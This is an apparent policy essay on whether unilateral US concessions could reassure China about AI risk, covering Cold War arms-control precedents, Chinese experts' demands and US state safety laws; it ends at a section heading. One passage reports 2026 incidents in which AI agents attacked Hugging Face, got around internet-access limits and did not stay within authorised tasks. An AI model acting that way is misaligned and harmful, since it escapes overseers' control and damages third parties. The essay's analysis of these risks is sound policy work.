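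Washington became more interested when Gorbachev offered inspections, which were harder for a dishonest government to offer than a halt alone. In December 1985 he wrote that if the US joined the testing halt, American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to settle questions about cheating. Moscow had resisted such visits for 25 years, and according to Time, the administration suddenly began to listen. It still refused to stop testing, but experts from the two countries met six times between July 1986 and July 1987, and in 1988 they measured explosions together at each other's test sites. Two older treaties limiting the size of underground explosions were ratified in 1990.

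Scholars disagree somewhat about how much the moratorium contributed. Alan Collins, quoted by Bidgood and Revill, argues that Moscow's persistence began to reduce Western suspicion. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman saw an effect mainly on the American public and US allies, and on only a few officials. As late as August 1986, a US government analysis held by the Reagan Library concluded that Gorbachev had extended the moratorium mainly to impress Reagan's Western critics.

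Gorbachev gave up much more in his second attempt. On 7 December 1988 he told the UN that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks within two years, whatever the West did. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. A Soviet government that planned to invade Western Europe, or to keep its own allies in line by force, needed those divisions far more than one that only wanted to defend itself. Western observers could also watch the tanks leave. Kydd uses the end of the Cold War as his main example of reassurance by costly signals.

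Despite Gorbachev's troop cuts, the new administration of George H. W. Bush spent months reviewing its policy before committing to work with him. Reagan had changed his mind before the cuts. In Moscow in the spring of 1988, he took back his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire", which *Geneva to Moscow* connects with Gorbachev's reforms at home. The cuts probably strengthened a change of opinion that had already begun.

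### The withdrawals of 1991

The quickest reply to a unilateral concession came in the autumn of 1991. On 27 September Bush announced that the US would eliminate its ground-launched tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons, remove others from its ships, and take its strategic bombers off alert. By the end of the next day, crews had moved the bombers away from their alert areas at all 11 bases (Koch, 2012, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*). Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar commitments, including eliminating nuclear artillery shells and halting nuclear tests for a year. A second exchange followed in January 1992 with Boris Yeltsin, by then the leader of an independent Russia.

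The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, according to Koch (2018). But Bush was giving up weapons that much of his government no longer wanted. The navy was already interested in removing nuclear missiles from its surface ships, and the Gulf War had shown what accurate conventional weapons could do. He would have gone ahead without a Soviet reply, because a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 had made him worry about who controlled the Soviet arsenal.

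Sokov and Potter explain in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow had the same worry, especially about tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus. It was also short of money, and a Soviet official put the savings from Gorbachev's measures at about 11 billion roubles. Even so, Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev recorded that many senior political and military officials doubted the American offer was genuine and needed persuading.

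As Corin points out in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, neither side could verify the other's withdrawals, and the promises were never legally binding. The episode shows that two governments that already trust each other fairly well and want the same thing can move faster without a treaty, but it is much weaker evidence of how to win over a suspicious rival.

### China and the anti-satellite pledge

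The only one of these concessions aimed partly at China did not impress it. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris committed the US not to conduct "destructive, direct-ascent, anti-satellite missile testing". In such a test, a missile launched from Earth destroys a satellite and leaves debris in orbit. Russia had conducted one five months earlier, and a Chinese test in 2007 had left thousands of pieces of debris. The US was the first country to make this promise, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News* (2022).

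China's Foreign Ministry answered the next day that it hoped the US would "truly assume the obligations of a major power" and end its "hypocritical practice" in space, Lokmat Times' *China says hope US will keep promises on anti-satellite weapons testing* (2022) reported. According to the South China Morning Post's *China’s military blasts US call to ban anti-satellite missile tests*, the Chinese military's newspaper noted that the US had begun such tests in 1959 and had conducted more of them than anyone else. The newspaper argued that the US no longer needed the tests, so the proposal would "strengthen themselves and weaken others". In the same article, a military commentator added that Washington had kept its other methods of attacking satellites.

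Reagan had made almost the same complaint about the Soviet moratorium. Both objections were self-serving but reasonable, because a country that has finished its tests loses little by stopping and gains if its rival stops too. An American offer to give up an AI practice that US developers no longer need would invite the same objection.

Later in 2022 the UN General Assembly backed the pledge in a resolution, but China and Russia voted against it. In a comment published with Bidgood and Revill's study, Tong Zhao argues that Moscow and Beijing now oppose even sensible measures more strongly if Washington proposes them. He suggests letting countries outside the rivalry take the lead. That might produce a better rule, but it would reassure Beijing less, because Beijing is unlikely to credit Washington with a sacrifice that appears to be somebody else's idea.

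### What separates the successes from the failures?

| Concession | Could the rival see it? | Military cost | Did the sender persist? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes | Low | For a few months | A treaty within two months |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Only partly | Low | Yes | A treaty, apparently without belief |
| Nuclear tests, 1985 | Mostly | Disputed | For 19 months | Refusal, then talks on verification |
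| Troops and tanks, 1988 | Yes | High | Yes | Growing trust |
| Tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | Only partly | Fairly low | Yes, with a second round | Similar cuts, announced in eight days |
| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Yes | Low | Yes | Rejection |

Visibility alone was not enough to reassure a rival, since China could see that the US had stopped its anti-satellite tests. Persistence helped Gorbachev, but it took years, and he changed his offers along the way.

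The concessions of 1963 and 1991 succeeded with little sacrifice, but they went to a rival that already had its own reasons to accept. In 1985 and 2022, the rival was suspicious and had no such reasons, and concessions that appeared to involve only a minor sacrifice achieved little at first. The troop cuts fit the theory best because only they involved both a large sacrifice and a rival that still had doubts, but they are a single case.

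Bidgood and Revill put more weight on timing. They suggest that unilateral steps work better when both sides have stopped expanding or modernising the weapons in question, as in 1991, and that "a fair amount of trust and mutual respect" must already exist. If that is right, such gestures work least well between rivals who distrust each other, even though those rivals need them most. They also recommend discussing a concession privately before announcing it. Bush telephoned Gorbachev before his announcement, but only on the same day. Bidgood and Revill cannot say whether the call, the two men's good relationship or the size of the cuts made the difference.

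### Selection bias and other explanations

Historians are more likely to write about gestures that led to treaties than about gestures that were ignored, so famous cases make unilateral concessions look more effective than they are. Bidgood and Revill warn that three American and Soviet examples cannot support a general rule. The same study covers a less famous case, Russia's 2019 promise not to deploy intermediate-range missiles unless the US did so first. The US accused Russia of having already broken the treaty that banned these missiles. According to the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich, Washington showed no interest in discussing the promise until early 2022. Russia dropped the promise in 2025.

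Leaders also tend to make concessions when relations are already improving or when they want to get rid of the weapon anyway, so relations might have improved without the concession.

Economic decline is the main alternative explanation for the Soviet cases. If Moscow could no longer afford its army, a hostile government might have made the same cuts, so they would reveal little about Gorbachev's intentions. The West may also have relaxed because the Soviet Union was becoming weaker, whatever its leaders wanted. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* says that by 1991 the country was "unraveling anyway".

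But decline doesn't by itself explain why Gorbachev chose to cut tank divisions in East Germany, when he could have saved money on forces that worried the West less. Wittner notes in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Gorbachev and his advisers denied that American military power had overawed them, and he gives much of the credit for disarmament to public critics of the arms race. But politicians' accounts of their own motives are weak evidence. Although the Soviet record is compatible with reassurance having worked, it cannot show how well reassurance would work for a country that is strong and getting stronger, as the US is in AI.

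### Why AI is harder

Nixon could order the Defense Department to dispose of its biological weapons, and Bush could take bombers off alert overnight, because the weapons belonged to the government. Private companies own the leading American AI models. To stop them from training a new model, a president would normally need a law or the companies' consent. As with licensing, Beijing might not count the companies' losses as Washington's own. The government does, however, directly control permission to export chips.

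AI is also harder to monitor. Satellites can photograph tanks and seismometers can detect a nuclear explosion, but a trained model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy. Data centres and large stocks of chips are easier to find, but finding them doesn't show what their owners are using them for. Biological weapons are the closest historical match, because the same laboratory can do permitted or forbidden work. Christopher Park, another contributor to Bidgood and Revill's study, warns that more openness about biology may therefore not increase confidence. He thinks governments could more easily be open about how they supervise sensitive research than about the research itself.

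Each superpower also had enough warheads to give up thousands and still destroy the other. Osgood's method depends on that kind of safety margin. AI has no comparable margin, and American officials may see any loss of speed as a loss of security. A pause in AI development would also cost companies revenue, whereas a halt to nuclear tests did not.

The Soviet arsenal remained just as usable during the 19 months without tests. If Chinese developers are only several months behind, as Chan estimated, an American pause of that length would give them time to overtake their American rivals. The pause would be a convincing signal, but even a sincere government would probably refuse it. Smaller steps would be easier to accept but might take too long. A dozen at two-month intervals would take two years, and by then the lead Washington was offering to limit might be gone.

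## What do Chinese officials and experts say would reassure them?

Chinese officials describe what they dislike in American AI policy far more often than they say what would reassure them. Their positive statements are mostly principles. Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, called for a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to the newsletter AI Safety in China (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). In July Xi Jinping said that countries should "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) interprets as indirect criticism of the American ban on selling China the best chips. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over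 Risks* (2026) reported that on 15 September Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China wanted the United Nations to play the main role in governing AI, and that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone. None of these statements includes a specific step that Washington could take to reassure China.

Chinese experts are more specific than officials. AI Safety in China cautions that their views are not official policy, though they help shape the domestic debate. Four of them have set out fairly clear conditions: Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, and Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University. Liu is probably the closest to the state, because CICIR has links to the Ministry of State Security.

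Their articles are limited evidence of what anyone in Beijing privately believes. Cai published her conditions in *China Daily*, an English-language state newspaper with many foreign readers, and experts who write for foreigners about cooperation are likely to be those who favour it. Censorship also affects what people publish. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) describes a DeepSeek researcher who speculated in a personal blog post that AI might lead to communism, then broke off because he worried about the censors. Nobody outside the Chinese government can yet compare its public statements on AI policy with what officials say in private, as historians can partly do for Soviet leaders.

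### Chips and market access

The biggest concession they seek from Washington is on chips. Chinese delegates wanted export controls lifted when the two governments held their first AI dialogue in Geneva in 2024, according to a commentary reposted by the blog ozardiplo (2026). In May 2026, Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by researchers at an AI governance centre where Cai is deputy director, called the chip issue the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity".

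The Fudan researchers were in effect asking for a dependable supply of chips on ordinary commercial terms, which is much more than a licence to buy them. The US Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, or roughly 750,000 in all. But US rules required sellers to pay the American government a share of the revenue and to route the chips through the United States for testing, and Chinese officials worried that someone could tamper with them on the way. The researchers concluded that China was unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access, or to build important computing facilities on a supply it considered unstable.

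Other experts do not make chips a condition. Sun separates competition over AI (including chips, models and export controls) from shared risks (such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and loss of control over AI agents). He told China Daily (*Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks*, 2026) that the two governments were increasingly looking for ways to stop friction in one area from disrupting the rest of the relationship. Liu likewise wants a minimum level of cooperation on risk to continue even if the technological competition gets worse. Xiao takes a position in between, asking for no new rounds of sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue.

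If the Fudan researchers' view prevails in Beijing, Washington cannot remove the suspicion without lifting the export controls, but it could make some progress with the controls in place if Liu's or Sun's view prevails.

### Disclosure by American companies

Liu made his proposals in September, just after Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. A Korean news report, 최's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, relays them from the South China Morning Post. Liu argued that US companies should take the lead in disclosing information about risks because most of the leading American models are closed, which increasingly worries people outside the companies. He also wanted closer supervision of frontier developers to keep a few of them from effectively deciding how the world governs AI.

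Liu asked for a common vocabulary. Officials, companies and researchers in both countries would have to agree on how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous, which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident, and when growing risk should lead a developer to slow or stop training. The two countries would not have to share core technology or model parameters, or adopt the same industrial policy. Instead of fixed red lines, Liu preferred a system that adjusts as the risks change, because AI is developing too quickly for anyone to say exactly when it stops being safe.

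Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution have already held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since 2019, and each has published three reports on AI terminology, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*. In her September article, Xiao proposed that a joint technical group meet regularly to compare evaluation methods, rules for reporting incidents and practices for releasing models. She would start smaller, with a designated emergency contact in each government. She also asked for safe places to meet, perhaps in third countries, where researchers could speak frankly without fear of trouble travelling later.

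A related demand is that the United States regulate its own companies before asking anything of China. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written by someone who has taken part in unofficial talks, reports that Chinese participants said Washington would strengthen its rules at home instead of racing ahead if it really feared frontier AI. Some of them also wondered why a country without a basic federal law on AI should lead the discussion of AI safety.

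Liu's request would favor Chinese companies. A rule that the companies with the most advanced closed models should disclose first would apply mainly to American companies, and their Chinese competitors could learn from the disclosures. But the request doesn't include the models themselves, so a sincere US government could grant much of it without giving up its lead.

### Equal standing

Much Chinese criticism concerns who sets the terms. Fudan University noted that, during the May summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington would apply American practices and values to AI models and then spread them worldwide. When Amodei, Altman and Musk called for slower development in September, *China Daily* compared their proposal to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

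In *Shared safety responsibility*, Cai set three conditions for cooperation: reciprocity, bounded scope and openness. She defines reciprocity as a two-way exchange of safety incident reports, methods of evaluating models and techniques for detecting deepfakes. She writes that China would not let Washington alone define the framework. China could accept shared terms and compatible evaluation formats, but it could not treat one country's own test results as an international standard or allow "intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters", according to the text on Fudan University's website.

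Bounded scope means that talks would cover a list of serious risks, including cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, autonomous systems that escape control, and AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Cai does not want AI security to become an "all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Her concern resembles Xi's complaint about overstretching national security, but Cai is more specific about what that involves.

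According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts fear that foreign evaluators could use joint tests to gather intelligence on Chinese AI companies, so they would probably regard "white-box" inspection, in which testers examine a model's internal workings, as crossing a red line. However, promises are hard to enforce if governments cannot check them this way.

Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, writes that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency gradually produce trust, while Chinese diplomats more often see trust as a precondition for cooperation. If she is right, an American offer to build a joint inspection system would look premature in Beijing, however fair its terms. A step Washington took alone would fit the Chinese view better because it would require nothing of China at the start.

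### The UN and developing countries

Cai uses "openness" to mean that a few technological powers should not run AI governance as a closed club and that developing countries must take part. Liu wants countries to make mature safety tools available to everyone as public goods. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) suggests joint pilot projects within the UN system, in fields such as disaster management and public health, and says that Chinese-American cooperation should not become a "G2".

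These requests suit Beijing's claim to speak for the developing world, but Chinese experts are not entirely consistent about them. Another CICIR essay, summarised by AI Safety in China, argues that only China and the United States have the capacity and influence to lead other countries toward effective AI governance. Presumably the two would lead and the UN would legitimise the result. A purely bilateral deal, even a generous one, would be difficult for Washington to use as reassurance because it could embarrass Beijing in front of the governments it says it represents.

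### Which requests could the three signals meet?

| Request | Binding limits on US developers | Export controls that do not cite AI safety | Reciprocal access for evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and market access | No | No, the controls remain | No |
| Disclosure by US companies | Yes, if the law requires public reports | No | Partly, since only the two sides see the results |
| Equal standing | Partly, since the US would accept limits itself | Partly, by removing one pretext | Yes, if both sides set the terms |
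| A role for the UN and developing countries | No | No | No, and it may look like a "G2" |

Binding limits would come closest to what Liu and the Chinese participants in unofficial talks ask for, especially if they also required companies to report incidents publicly. A law that restricted American companies but kept their safety reports secret would meet the demand to regulate at home first, but not the demand for disclosure.

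If Washington stopped citing AI risk to justify denying China chips, it would meet only part of Cai's objection, because it would still cite national security, which Xi objects to. Reciprocal access to models could give China equal standing, provided testers only put questions to the models and did not examine their weights.

None of the three measures would give China chips on ordinary terms or the UN a larger role. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese observers also doubt that American commitments last, since Congress or a later president could undo them, and the measures would do little to ease that doubt. A law would be harder to reverse than the other two. But according to Fudan University, Cai told a Chinese news site that three successive US administrations had all regarded China as their most important competitor in AI, and one law is unlikely to persuade her that this has changed.

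Xiao's smaller requests, such as safe venues and a pause in new sanctions before talks, are easy to grant. Granting them would therefore prove little, because even a government that wanted to contain China could delay new sanctions for a month.

### What if the charge is tactical?

China would benefit from most of these concessions, including access to better chips and more information about American models, whether or not its officials fear containment. The requests therefore do not prove that the fear is real, and officials who allege containment only as a bargaining tactic could accept a concession and keep making the allegation.

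Beijing will probably keep saying that Western AI risk proposals are meant to contain China, whatever signal it receives, but it can still change its conduct. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention although its military apparently never believed that the US had disarmed. A visible American sacrifice would also make the accusation less persuasive to its other audiences, including the developing countries whose support Beijing wants. Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests may likewise have influenced the American public and US allies more than it influenced Reagan's officials.

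Chinese officials and advisers also differ in their motives. Carnegie Endowment researchers (2025) judged that the experts behind CnAISDA, China's counterpart to Western AI safety institutes, appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic risk, and saw signs that the group may be influencing Chinese leaders. A real American concession would give such people an argument against colleagues who think the West only wants to hold China back.

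Still, if the containment accusation is mostly tactical, Washington would give up just as much to send a signal and gain fairly little. It would want to find out early whether the accusation is sincere or mostly tactical.

### How to tell belief from tactics

Official statements are the easiest evidence to collect, but they are easy to misread because Chinese spokespeople may soften their language before a summit and harden it afterwards. A change in wording would mean more if it matched the American concession and lasted through the next dispute. For instance, if Washington stopped citing safety as a reason for chip controls, an official who had sincerely objected to safety being used as a pretext should drop that charge while still complaining about the controls, whereas an official who used the charge as a bargaining tool would have no reason to drop it.

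One sentence from a leader is weak evidence even of policy. In July, Xi called for encouraging "open source and openness" (quoted in Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*). But in 2026 Beijing also announced draft export controls that an analyst at CNAS, a Washington think tank, saw as a possible turn away from releasing models openly (CNAS 2026).

In his September article on AI security for a Chinese cybersecurity journal, Chen Yixin listed restrictions on technology exports among six main risks, according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian report based on Newsweek. This is some evidence that the charge is sincere, since a charge invented for negotiations should appear mainly in statements to foreigners. The evidence is limited because Chen knew that foreigners would read the article too.

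Reciprocal disclosure would be stronger evidence because each government would have to reveal information it might prefer to keep private. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share with each other. Outsiders could see whether China adopted such a requirement after American companies began to disclose more, and the US government would know whether Beijing ever reported an embarrassing incident.

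Suppose, using invented figures, that Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that the accusation is sincere. Suppose also that Beijing would answer American disclosure with its own 40% of the time if the accusation is sincere, and 10% of the time if it is tactical. Chinese disclosure would then raise Washington's estimate to 80%, while silence would lower it only to 40%, because Beijing may have other reasons to stay silent. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, thinks China's handling of COVID-19 suggests that it would withhold information after a major AI incident, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

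Safety rules that China adopts without any American concession would help show whether Beijing fears AI itself or merely offers to discuss safety in return for chips. The evidence so far points toward real concern. A framework issued under the guidance of China's internet regulator in September 2024 warned that future AI might replicate itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version made preventing loss of control a governing principle, and China has since begun writing rules for AI agents, according to NDTV's *How China Is Tackling The Threat Of AI Escaping Human Control*. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. However, it did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view, as jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on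 superintelligence*.

All this happened while American export controls were in force, so Beijing was not waiting for concessions first. This makes it less likely that Chinese officials object to Western proposals because they think the risk is imaginary. It does not show that they sincerely believe the proposals are meant to contain China, because a government can fear AI and still exaggerate its grievances. In Schaefer's interpretation, China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem.

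An offer of chips would be the most direct test of whether China's complaints about market access are sincere. China's reluctance to buy the H200 could reflect either fear of dependence or a wish to protect domestic chipmakers, which already supplied more than 41% of the Chinese market for AI accelerators in 2025. If Washington offered the same chips without the revenue share and the detour for testing, and guaranteed supply for several years, a government that mainly feared dependence should buy at least some of them. If China still refused, its complaints would look more like tactics. Washington is unlikely to make this offer just to learn China's motives, since it would have to supply the chips that the controls exist to withhold.

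## Do the limits already placed on US developers count as a signal?

Chinese participants in unofficial talks have said that Washington would regulate its own companies first if it really feared frontier AI. American frontier developers face some binding safety rules, but state governments wrote them, and the White House has spent the past year trying to stop or override such laws. President Trump has signed one set of limits himself, an accord with six companies that has no legal force.

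### What the states require

The main law in force in December 2026 is the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). It covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations (a hundred trillion trillion), and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. Amodei's essay discussed much the same dangers.

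A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for these risks and how it decides whether to release a model. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services and send the office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

New York and Illinois have since adopted similar laws, and California has added a second one.

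| Law | In force | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Can it stop training or release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Now | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, a report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours and registration | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Only if a company has not registered |
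| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | The same | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Only if a company has not registered |
| California SB 813 | January 2027 | Auditors of AI models | A state agency sets criteria for approving auditors by 2028 | None for developers | No |

Because the big developers operate throughout the country, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard. (The EU's AI Act also reaches American companies that operate in Europe, but Beijing would hardly credit Washington with that.)

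None of these laws lets an official block a model because it is dangerous. If a company covered by SB 53 finds that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon, it has to publish a summary of that finding when it releases the model, but the law doesn't forbid the release. If the company's own framework ruled out releasing such a model, the state's Attorney General could sue for up to $1 million. But the company could change its framework before the release, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

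The registration rules are less strict than they look. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing or deploying a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. But the statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

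Illinois goes furthest with its annual audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the other two states have no equivalent. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets auditors read the company's unredacted safety documents. They report on whether the company has followed the law and how well its internal controls work, but they do not have to decide whether its models are safe enough to release. SB 813 is weaker still, because no developer has to hire one of the approved auditors, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

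California legislators cut their bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, which listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters. New York cut both of its maximums by 90%, to the current $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For the smallest company in the top revenue bracket, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue. A US government that wanted to stay ahead of China could accept laws like these without much worry, so their differential cost is low.

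The limits do a little better on visibility. Anyone in Beijing can read the published frameworks and risk summaries, which partly provide the disclosure Liu Chong asked of American companies. But companies can redact these documents to protect trade secrets or national security, and the incident reports that interest Liu are confidential. California's SB 53 also exempts risks from lawful federal activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so it would do little to reassure a Chinese official worried about American military AI.

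### Washington against the states

The federal government has tried several times to block or override state AI laws. In 2025 a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on such laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act a few days later, according to the National Law Review.

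The White House also intervened in Utah, a Republican state. In February 2026 it told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill with nearly the same thresholds and duties as SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate.

In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Its four-page framework covers topics including children's safety, fraud and energy costs. The Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development* points out that the framework omits safety evaluation of frontier models, international coordination and verification, and that it advises against a new federal body to make AI rules. Washington has also penalised a developer for limiting the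 use of its own models. The institute describes how the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company kept its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. None of these executive measures is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws.

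Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 explicitly yields to federal preemption. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. It would stop states from placing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the state laws.

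The November midterm elections changed the prospects for preemption. Democrats won both chambers, and on 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would set a federal minimum and let stronger state laws stand. She has not released the full text. The US still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it unclear what the new majority would do about AI, although more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

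Beijing has good reason not to count the state laws as concessions by Washington. State legislators have no say over export controls, so their votes are not evidence of whether the federal government wants to contain China. When California enacted SB 813, the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, presented it as a response to a federal government that was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. A Chinese official could cite that statement as evidence that Washington had not limited itself.

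The federal campaign against state laws is some evidence that Washington is not sincere about AI risk. It also has innocent explanations, since technology companies complain that differing state rules are expensive to follow. To illustrate with invented figures, if a sincere government would fight its states' safety laws with probability 0.3 and one seeking to contain China would do so with probability 0.5, the campaign should lower Beijing's estimate that Washington is sincere from 30% to about 20%.

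### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Forbes and the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, and Trump said he would appoint someone to supervise the arrangement. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported.

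Unlike the state laws, the accord has no attribution problem, because the president himself signed it. But he gave up nothing by signing. The accord is close to cheap talk, because a government trying to contain China would have been just as willing to hold the ceremony, and a company that meant to ignore the accord could have signed as easily as one that meant to keep it.

The president's accord has a little value as evidence. A company that publicly broke its promises would be somewhat embarrassed, and an honest external auditor would make a breach easier to discover. A company could also face a small legal penalty, a fine of up to $1 million, if it wrote the promises into the safety framework that California requires and then didn't follow them. Enforcing the accord this way, which is the strongest enforcement available, would rely on a kind of state law that the president's administration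 has been trying to get rid of.

### The companies' own pauses

The largest visible sacrifices of 2026 came from the companies. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, another agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other work in which its most capable models use tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests. Anthropic wrote in August that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several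 weeks.

These decisions delayed the companies, and probably reduced their revenue, in a very competitive market. They are reasonable evidence that the companies take loss of control seriously. But a company whose product has just attacked strangers also has commercial reasons to stop and fix it, including lawsuits, angry customers and the risk of stricter regulation. Limiting these harms may offset part of what it loses by pausing.

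These limits reveal very little about the government's motives. No state law required the pauses, and Trump had rejected a general slowdown. Either a sincere government or one bent on containment could have left a company alone while it spent a few weeks repairing a faulty model. Washington's reaction to a longer pause would be more informative. If US officials still supported the pause while Chinese developers were catching up, Beijing would have some reason to think those officials cared more about safety than about the lead. Pressing the company to restart would increase the suspicion of containment.

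### What a domestic rule can reveal

Even if Washington passed a federal version of these laws, so that the decision was clearly its own, Beijing would still have to work out what the law showed about US intentions toward China. American politicians have many domestic reasons to regulate AI, such as voters' worries and fear of cyberattacks, and a government can have all of these reasons and still be trying to hold China back.

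In an example with invented figures, Beijing considers 100 possible US governments. Forty fear AI and 60 do not, and 70% of each group want to contain China. Half of the governments that fear AI would pass the law, but only a tenth of the others would. If the law passes, 26 possible governments remain, of which 20 fear AI. Beijing should therefore raise its estimate of the chance that Washington fears AI from 40% to 77%. Its estimate of the chance that Washington wants containment should stay at 70%, because governments that want containment are as likely to pass the law as those that don't.

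The second estimate changes only if the law would hurt a government that wants containment. If the law would slow American developers enough to deter half of the governments that want containment and would otherwise have passed it, the estimate falls from 70% to 54%. Requirements to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours are unlikely to slow developers that much.

The example also assumes that fear of AI and a wish for containment are unrelated, when they may go together. Amodei thinks a comfortable lead over China makes it possible to slow down safely, and a government that agreed with him would want both domestic safety rules and tighter chip controls. Lau and colleagues describe a bipartisan push in Congress for stricter chip controls in the same month that voters elected a majority expected to act on AI. If Beijing sees the two arrive together, a domestic safety law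 might even strengthen its suspicion that the US wants to contain China.

### Is a cost more convincing if nobody staged it?

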